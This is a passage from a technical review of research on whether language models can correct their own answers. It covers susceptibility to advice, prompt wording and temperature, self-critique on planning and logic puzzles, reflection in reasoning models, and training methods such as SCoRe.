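For longer tasks, Zhang and colleagues read the models' logs and described the failures in terms of human cognitive biases. In a text simulation of household chores, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% on the second attempt. Some runs showed "overthinking", in which the model kept making plans without acting. In others, the model lost track of the required command format in a long prompt, which the researchers attribute to "cognitive overload". In one run that showed "perfectionism", the model had already moved two pillows to a sofa one at a time,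 but then failed because it tried to carry both at once.

These labels describe the failures but do not establish their cause. Even after a success, the model received a review prompt for a new plan with actions "that you should have taken", wording that implies the first attempt had failed. The model also had to repeat the whole chore, so some successes would have become failures by chance.

### Holding to a visible answer and yielding to advice

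Models can also resist changing their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In the second turn, the prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

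| Advice | Changed, first answer visible | Changed, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | near 0% |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The 12% is calculated from the reported average for the three kinds of advice. It reflects random variation and small differences in the prompt, since the model had no new information. When Gemma's answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Showing the answer also made the model overconfident by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

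The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect, because Gemma changed its first answer 74.5% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues replaced it with the wrong one in a test that asked which of two numbers was even. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones in the latitude test. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports a similar bias in experiments with up to 19 models.

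Opposing advice had too much influence. If a model gives its answer a probability *p* of being right, and an independent adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the answer a new probability of

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This falls below one half only when *a* is greater than *p*, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

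| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, yet Gemma usually followed it unless Gemma's confidence in its own answer was above 77%. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

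Kumaran and colleagues attribute this imbalance to a special sensitivity to contradiction. But trusting all advice too much would produce part of it, because a confident model has little room to become more confident. If a model was 75% confident and treated an adviser with 80% accuracy as always right, its confidence would move 2.3 times as far as it should after opposing advice and 1.4 times as far as it should after agreeing advice.

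Seeing its own answer can therefore make a model more likely to keep it when nothing in the conversation opposes it, while opposition can make the same model change its answer more than the evidence justifies. A neutral request for review may leave errors uncorrected, while one that implies a mistake may overturn right answers along with wrong ones. The first answer can have this effect even though, in PACT, it was never the most influential part of the prompt when a model kept a right answer.

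### Neutral wording, temperature and stated confidence

Liu and colleagues argue that self-correction works if the prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero. *Temperature* controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Their neutral prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA with and without reasoning in the first answer, and with the review's verdict placed before or after its reasoning:

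| First answer | Review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict first | 75.92% | 76.00% |
| With reasoning | Reasoning first | 75.92% | 76.49% |
| Without reasoning | Verdict first | 75.35% | 74.77% |
| Without reasoning | Reasoning first | 75.35% | 75.92% |

The percentages fit a set of 1,221 questions, so the results range from a loss of seven right answers to a gain of seven. In the last row, the model needed a review to match the accuracy it reached in a single call when asked for reasoning at the start. The evidence that neutral wording prevents harm is much stronger than the evidence that it helps. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find problems, its accuracy on this dataset fell by half.

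Models can still abandon right answers when the first prompt is neutral. Zhang and colleagues also told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect, and o1-preview abandoned 23.3% of its right BoolQ answers, more than after "Are you sure?". In the next message, they asked the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, which again implied that there were some.

The argument for zero temperature concerns the verdict. If a model gives "the answer is right" a probability α at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature *T* is

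α^(1/*T*) / [α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)]

With α = 0.8, the model rejects its answer 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 6% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces chance rejections, but it also makes the model more likely to reject a right answer when α is below 0.5. If α is 0.4, for example, the model rejects the right answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at zero. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt self-correction in GPT-3.5 but had less effect on GPT-4. Laban and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout the FlipFlop experiment, and accuracy still fell.

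Another approach is to revise only doubtful answers. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 100 GSM8K questions ten times each and separated the 87 with consistent answers from the other 13. Telling the model that its answer had problems lowered accuracy from 82.75% to 77.35% on the consistent group and raised it from 27.69% to 39.23% on the rest. The gain averages only one and a half questions per run, but it is consistent with low starting accuracy favouring revision, since there are more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to break.

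Li and colleagues then put the condition into the prompt, telling the model to keep its answer if it was very confident and to update it otherwise. If the answer changed, a further prompt asked the model to choose between the two. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions, at zero temperature:

| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | Confidence prompt | Confidence prompt and final choice |
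|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of model and question set when the method included the final choice, though often by less than a percentage point. The confidence prompt alone lowered accuracy in two of the 20, although the paper claims consistent improvement.

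The full procedure uses two calls per question, or three if the answer changes, and the table compares it with a single call. In one comparison, Li and colleagues took ten samples per question, but they used them to decide which answers to review rather than to take a vote. On GSM8K, their full procedure gained 3.6 and 2.2 points with the two versions of GPT-3.5. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a vote among three answers raised the score of another version of GPT-3.5 by 5.8 points. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it gives no reason to prefer the confidence prompt where voting is possible.

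### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Avoiding needless changes doesn't fix answers that were already wrong. In the results for Mistral Large 2512 given earlier, 255 of 289 wrong answers were still wrong after the review. This count doesn't show whether the model kept its answer, repeated the same mistake in another form or made a new mistake.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) examined repeated mistakes on an open-ended task. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to produce new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing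 test item. The models invented items in half of the sessions and searched for existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

Only 59 of the 256 first items (23.0%) were valid. The model then explained why each rejected item had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose to 44.1% on average, but 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers had categorized recurred in the same category. The repeat rate was 85.3% for invented items and 75.0% for items found by searching. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

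The gain in valid items is weak evidence of self-correction. As with oracle labels, outside judges decided which items to retry, so the score could not fall. Retries with the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt would have raised the share of valid items to about 41%. The true figure for blind retries is probably somewhat lower, because the weaker models had more failures to retry.

Some repetition would occur by chance because there were only a few categories of failure, so the experiment included a useful comparison in its plain retries, for which the model received no written advice. Among retries that failed, written advice made the model only slightly less likely to repeat the original kind of failure. It did so in 88.8% of cases without advice, 84.7% with step-by-step instructions, 84.4% with an explanation and 83.6% with keywords.

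Errors by the judges may account for some of the repeated failures. The judges were three of the language models being tested, and an item failed if any one of them rejected it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of people, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that misapplied a rule could reject the second item for the same mistaken reason as the first.

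## Checking answers against explicit rules

If self-critique works anywhere, it should work on tasks with explicit rules. The rules can be applied in simple steps, and anyone who applies them correctly will reach the same verdict. A model that judges whether a trick question is valid has no fixed standard to apply, because people can disagree about the answer.

### A Blocksworld plan

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks, one at a time, between stacks on a table. A block is *clear* if the hand isn't holding it and nothing is on top of it. There are four actions. Each has *preconditions*, which must be true before the action, and *effects*, which are true after it:

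| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is not clear, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y is clear |

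A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when that action is taken and the goal is true at the end. Researchers usually write these rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that programs such as VAL can read.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five blocks. Blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 are stacked in that order from the bottom up, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5 and 1 on 4. The model's first plan began by unstacking 5 from 2. This is allowed because 5 is on 2, 5 is clear and the hand is empty. The hand now holds 5, and 2 is clear. The next action, putting 5 down, has to be checked against this new state, and so on through the plan.

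The first eight actions were legal and left 3 on top of 2, with 5 on top of 3. The ninth was to pick up 2. The hand was empty and 2 was on the table, but the action was illegal because 2 was not clear, with 3 on top of it, so the plan was invalid. The model rejected the plan at this action for the right reason, but also wrongly claimed that 2 was not on the table. Its second plan tried to lift 3 while 5 was still on top. Its third reached the goal in six actions but then added an illegal and unnecessary seventh. The model rejected both plans and accepted its fourth, which was valid.

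### GPT-4 as the judge of its own plans

Earlier results on the same puzzle were much less encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. The model critiqued its own plans for up to 15 rounds, stopping when it approved one. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single plan and 55 with self-critique. When VAL, a plan-checking program, judged the plans instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

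Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. The false acceptance rate of 84% overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an ordinary invalid plan, because most of the invalid plans it rejected led to another attempt and so were never final plans. But 41% of the 92 final plans it approved were invalid, which is the risk to a user.

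Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to the Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names such as "attack" and "feast" for the actions. Their Blocksworld scores of 40% and 55% match the earlier ones and come from the same research group, so they are probably the same runs rather than a replication. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain:

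| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh guesses | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, 25 fresh guesses | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

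Self-critique lowered accuracy in every domain except Blocksworld. In a separate test on prepared solutions, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so it usually discarded a right answer when it found one.

False rejections don't fully explain the loss. The later guesses must also have been worse than the first, because otherwise the last of 15 would have been right as often as the first. GPT-4's misleading criticism is a likely reason. In one colouring, three pairs of connected points had matching colours, but GPT-4 reported only one of these pairs, along with a pair that was not connected. It also invented connections in 72 of 100 correct colourings. In Blocksworld, it rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an illegal action, but correctly identified the action and its unmet preconditions in only eight.

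In the "fresh guesses" condition, Stechly and colleagues removed the criticism and repeated the original prompt until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the guesses ran out. With fifteen guesses, this kept 60% of the gain from detailed feedback in Blocksworld, 70% in the Game of 24 and all of it in the other two domains. They conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

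They also write that the amount of detail in the feedback made very little difference, but it did matter in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when the feedback identified the first error and 60% when it indicated only that the plan was wrong. Tyen and colleagues likewise found that giving a model the correct location of an error helps it revise.

Voting barely helped in any domain. These problems have many right solutions, so even correct answers seldom match.

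### Asking GPT-4 to write out the check

Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. The table compares this with the original check. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of problems that the whole self-critique loop solved.

| | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 20.7 → 4.3 | 3 → 32 |
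| Graph colouring | 6.5 → 10.7 | 95.8 → 60.2 | 2 → 0 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 → 7.6 | 15.5 → 23.9 | 55 → 53 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 → 3.2 | 97.1 → 72.8 | 0 → 5 |

The Game of 24 result from Stechly and colleagues is a clear success for intrinsic self-correction, although people often cite their paper as evidence against it. GPT-4 solved 5% of the problems with a single answer and 32% when it checked its own answers in writing, close to the 38% it reached with detailed feedback from a sound verifier. The researchers emphasize that a gap remained and that the written checks took 17 times as many output tokens.

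The same change did not help in Blocksworld or graph colouring. Checking an expression in the Game of 24 takes only three operations, while a plan may have a dozen actions, and checking each one depends on the state left by the previous actions. Checking a colouring doesn't require tracking state, but GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct colourings.

### A stricter check with Gemini 1.5 Pro

The experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, appeared in December 2025 but used models from October 2024. Their main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the procedure was as follows:

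1. *Plan.* The prompt contains the rules in PDDL, usually 16 solved examples, and the new problem. The model writes a plan.
2. *Check.* A second prompt contains the rules, the problem and the plan. For each action, the model has to write down the preconditions, check whether they are met and write down the resulting state. It ends by calling the plan correct or wrong, or by reporting that the goal was not reached.
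3. *Revise or stop.* If the model calls the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise, the system adds the plan and the criticism to the planning prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

In some runs, the model checked each plan five times and the majority verdict was used. VAL scored the final plans, but it was part of the loop only in a comparison condition, where it replaced the model as judge. The last column shows the gain the model achieved by itself as a share of the gain with VAL.

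| | First plan | Self-critique | VAL as judge | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| The same, with five votes | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
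| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve moving a robot through rooms using keys. On Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with five votes, about the same as the 37.3% for VAL. Gemini therefore did nearly as well as a perfect judge on some tasks, but much worse on larger Blocksworld problems and hard Mini-Grid problems.

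Other models improved too. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved slightly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

Most of Gemini's remaining errors as a judge were false acceptances. It very rarely rejected a valid plan, so the loop seldom spoiled one. GPT-4 had the opposite problem in graph colouring.

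### Which instructions produced the gain

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Each row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it:

| Version | First plan | Final plan | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Single verdict instead of votes | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
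| No example critiques | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No rules in the checking prompt | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| No three-step instruction for each action | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asked the model to verify the plan with a chain of thought but lost almost all of the gain, so a general request to reason was not enough. Removing the instruction to check the preconditions and write down the new state caused the largest single drop, about ten points. Removing the rules lowered the score by about five points, perhaps because Gemini had already learned how Blocksworld works. Each change also reduced the number of calls, which suggests that a less thorough judge approved plans sooner.

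Requiring two favourable verdicts, with a tie counted as a rejection, worked as well as taking five votes and reached 84.5% accuracy. This fits with false acceptance being the main error.

The example critiques used some outside help. Bohnet and colleagues started with one handwritten critique, generated the others with the model, and kept those whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. The 89.3% result used eight such examples. However, accuracy in this test was 79.7% with the examples and 79.5% without them, so they can't explain most of the gain.

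A more serious weakness is that the baseline was a single plan from one call, while the full procedure used an average of 14 calls per problem. A fairer comparison would have Gemini write fresh plans and submit each one to the same check, without receiving any criticism. That would show whether the criticism helps or whether several attempts and a good check are enough. Bohnet and colleagues did not report such a test.

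The planning prompt also told the model to provide only the plan, so the model didn't track the blocks in writing when it produced the first plan. The checking prompt required it to do so for every action. The first call might have achieved some of the improvement if its prompt had asked the model to write down the state as it planned. In Movie, one of nine small planning domains in a further test, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 100%. An earlier study had also reached 100% there with chain-of-thought prompting and no self-critique, so the low starting score was probably due more to the first prompt than to the difficulty of the task.

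### Satisfiability, multiple choice and word games

Stav and colleagues tested five models or model families from 2025 and 2026 on 234 satisfiability problems. In one example, the model had to assign true or false to 19 variables so that all 40 conditions held. A review prompt then told the model to check each condition in turn, and accuracy rose significantly for every model. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 78.63% to 92.74%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.68% to 82.91%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

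At most 2.1% of all the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one. The break rate can be higher because it counts only the problems a model first solved. For Mistral Large 2512, the 2.1% was five problems out of the 81 it had first solved, a break rate of 6.2%. This is still far below the same model's 35.1% on the difficult multiple-choice questions described earlier.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same contrast. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages. Stav and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

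| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% → 93.6% | 42 of 57 (73.7%) | 0 of 177 (0%) |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 51 of 260 (19.6%) | 53 of 140 (37.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 22 of 178 (12.4%) | 17 of 22 (77.3%) |

On satisfiability, Haiku fixed most of its errors and kept every right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy rose slightly even though it abandoned 17 of its 22 right answers. Blind guessing would score up to 20% because the questions have five or more options, so this small rise is not good evidence that the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. Among the other models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly on both multiple-choice sets, while Mistral and Gemini Pro did not improve significantly on either.

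The word games show that self-correction depends heavily on having something definite to check. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others, and there is no single correct clue. Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It improved on Wordle, where each guess has to fit letter clues from earlier guesses. But the Wordle prompt described the first guess as another player's suggestion, which may have made the model more willing to reject it.

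To test whether easier checking leads to larger gains, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 types of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 (where 1 would mean identical rankings) with how easily an answer could be checked, and 0.54 with how much reasoning the task required. For individual models, the correlation with ease of checking ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku. Bracket-matching problems were rated the easiest to check, at 83 out of 100, but gained only 3.1 points. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who has what from a list of clues, were rated 36 and gained 16.2.

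The prompts may have produced part of the pattern. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt called for a short answer or a single letter, while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning. That change would help most on tasks that need more reasoning, even if reviewing the earlier answer added nothing. Stav and colleagues had checked that the review prompts added no task information, but allowing the model to reason can affect results just as much. The first prompt for Humanity's Last Exam did call for step-by-step reasoning, so that comparison is fairer. None of these tests compared the second pass with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute.

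### Why the results differ

Stating the rules in the prompt doesn't explain why Gemini did so much better than GPT-4 in Blocksworld, because both models had them. The form of the rules and the way the model checked them seem to matter more. Bohnet and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the checking prompts from the GPT-4 study, with a single solved example for planning:

| Checking prompt and language of the problem | First plan | After self-critique |
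|---|---|---|
| Original check, English | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Step-by-step check, English | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| Original check, PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| Step-by-step check, PDDL | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With English descriptions, Gemini did worse than GPT-4 both before and after self-critique. So its 89.3% depended heavily on PDDL, a detailed checking procedure and more solved examples, and can't be explained simply by Gemini being a better planner. But Gemini gained more from the step-by-step prompt than GPT-4 did, so the prompt's effect depends on the model.

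Results from the other models suggest the same thing. With the newer procedure, GPT-4o started close to GPT-4's 40% and gained 21 points, while GPT-4 gained 15. Gemma did not improve on Blocksworld with the same procedure. In a later study of planning agents, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs.

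Better models still need an outside check when one is available. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used the plan checker VAL to discard invalid plans, because a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. If no checker exists for a problem, a model can sometimes help to build one. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), the model translated each plan into a formal description, which a program called NuSMV then tested. A bad translation can make the result wrong, and sometimes NuSMV could not produce a result.

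It is unclear why Gemini judged plans so much better in PDDL than in English when the rules were the same. It is also unclear why GPT-4 rejected most correct graph colourings while the newer models kept nearly all their correct satisfiability answers. Checking the two kinds of answer is much alike, since each condition can be tested separately. The newer models may be better judges, but neither Bohnet and colleagues nor Stav and colleagues tested them on graph colouring.

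## Reflection inside reasoning models and what training adds

Reasoning models often check their work unprompted. After reaching an answer, they write "wait" and go through the problem again before committing to a final answer. This happens within a single response, so an experimenter can't measure it by comparing answers before and after a review prompt.

### Comparing the first candidate answer with the last

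In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead located every point in the chain of reasoning where the model states an answer. They gave another language model, gpt-oss-120b, the problem and the chain split into numbered lines. It listed each line that contained a *candidate answer*, a value that answers the question directly or after one trivial step. If the problem asks for the last three digits of N, a line saying that N is 2,016 contains the candidate answer 16.

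A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. If the right answer is 16 and the candidates are 24, 16 and 16, the model corrected its answer and then confirmed it. Kang and colleagues call everything after the first candidate *reflection*. People who checked 426 candidates from 100 chains judged that about 94% had been extracted correctly.

The study covered eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 responses from each model. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives averages over the five sets. The last column is calculated from the average token counts.

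| | First candidate right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Tokens spent on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 17% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 29% |
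| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 30% |

In their text, Kang and colleagues report gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points and token shares of 16.8% to 47.8%. These shares are somewhat higher than the paper's own averages imply.

A model whose first answer is right four times out of five should usually confirm it, so the 90% figure is not as bad as it sounds. The net gains equal about 7% to 19% of the number of wrong first answers. Reflection also raised average accuracy for all eight models, whereas prompted reviews often lowered it. It lowered accuracy in only three of the 40 combinations of model and problem set.

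Some of the gain may come from extraction errors, since a correct first answer counts as wrong if the extractor copied it incorrectly. The largest gains, up to 8.6 points, were on OlympiadBench. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number and easy to extract, six of the eight models gained less than a point.

The models also did too much of their reflection on easy problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers on Math500, the easiest set, but only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. On Math500, Magistral-Small wrote about 3,500 tokens to reach its first candidate answer and another 5,900 after it.

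Kang and colleagues tested whether rechecking was worthwhile by cutting it short. A small trained model detected the first candidate answer in Qwen3-8B's output and ended the reasoning there, which saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Another small model then predicted from the question alone which problems needed more rechecking, and the reasoning on those continued to the third candidate. With this addition, the method saved 24.5% of the tokens and accuracy was 81.8%. Rechecking therefore improves accuracy somewhat, but uses many tokens for each additional correct answer.

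The method does not measure corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer. If a model fixes a sign error halfway through a calculation, the fix counts as part of the first try. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote almost 12,000 tokens on an average AIME 2025 problem before its first candidate, so it could have made many such corrections. The gains in the table therefore measure only the value of rechecking a finished answer, and self-correction across the whole chain may contribute much more.

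### Why a model rechecks an answer it keeps

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, trace some of the rechecking to a hidden first guess. They had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer the model reached by reasoning. On the half of the questions where the two differed most, the reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly worked out an answer of 3 but kept rechecking it, apparently because its immediate guess was 2.

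To test causation, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stated an answer in its reasoning. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy changed little. On AIME 2024 it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. But a model that can't see the question can't check its answer against it, so the reasoning might have become shorter whatever caused the rechecking. A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. The model rechecked more after they trained wrong guesses into it and less after they trained in right ones.

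Making a model recheck a wrong answer seldom fixes it. In *EDGE-GRPO*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected several small models' wrong answers to mathematics problems, added a phrase such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here" and let each model continue. Most of the models corrected fewer than 5% of their errors, and none corrected more than 10%. The two models trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 did better than the others. Tsui's models corrected at least half of the errors after "Wait", but someone else had made those errors, whereas the models in *EDGE-GRPO* had already failed the problems themselves.

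### Training on chains with more rechecking

Longer chains with more reflection usually make better training data, which seems odd if reflection rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this using chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each chain at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. This gave one training set per cut position, each with 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first candidate answer covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405 because its chains were longer.

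Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of reasoning chains. With Qwen3-8B's chains, training on six candidate answers instead of one raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecking exposes the model to several approaches to the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try, but they did not test this explanation.

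These chains mostly repeated a right answer, so they contained few corrections to learn from. Kang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, choosing 6,000 problems that each had two chains, one that corrected a wrong candidate and one in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of correcting chains from 0% to 100%. Accuracy showed no trend, and neither did the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one, which stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

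Tsui found that training on reasoning traces helped a chat model correct errors inserted into its own turn. The two results are compatible because all the training sets in this experiment contained rechecking and differed only in whether the rechecking changed the answer.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points.

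### Why copied corrections don't transfer

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, however the model reaches it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that rewards the correction itself. SCoRe trains a model to answer each problem twice. Between the attempts, the model receives a fixed prompt that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", whether or not the first answer is wrong.

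They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on examples of correction. Some examples were the model's own successful corrections, and others paired one of its wrong answers with a right answer to the same problem. The table shows the results on 500 problems from MATH, with fix and break rates calculated from the published figures:

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
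|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

One of the two reasons imitation failed was *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the trained model makes. As it trained on the pairs, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own.

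An experiment with programs showed the same mismatch. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on pairs, repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. A model's skill at repairing another model's errors is therefore a poor guide to whether it can repair its own.

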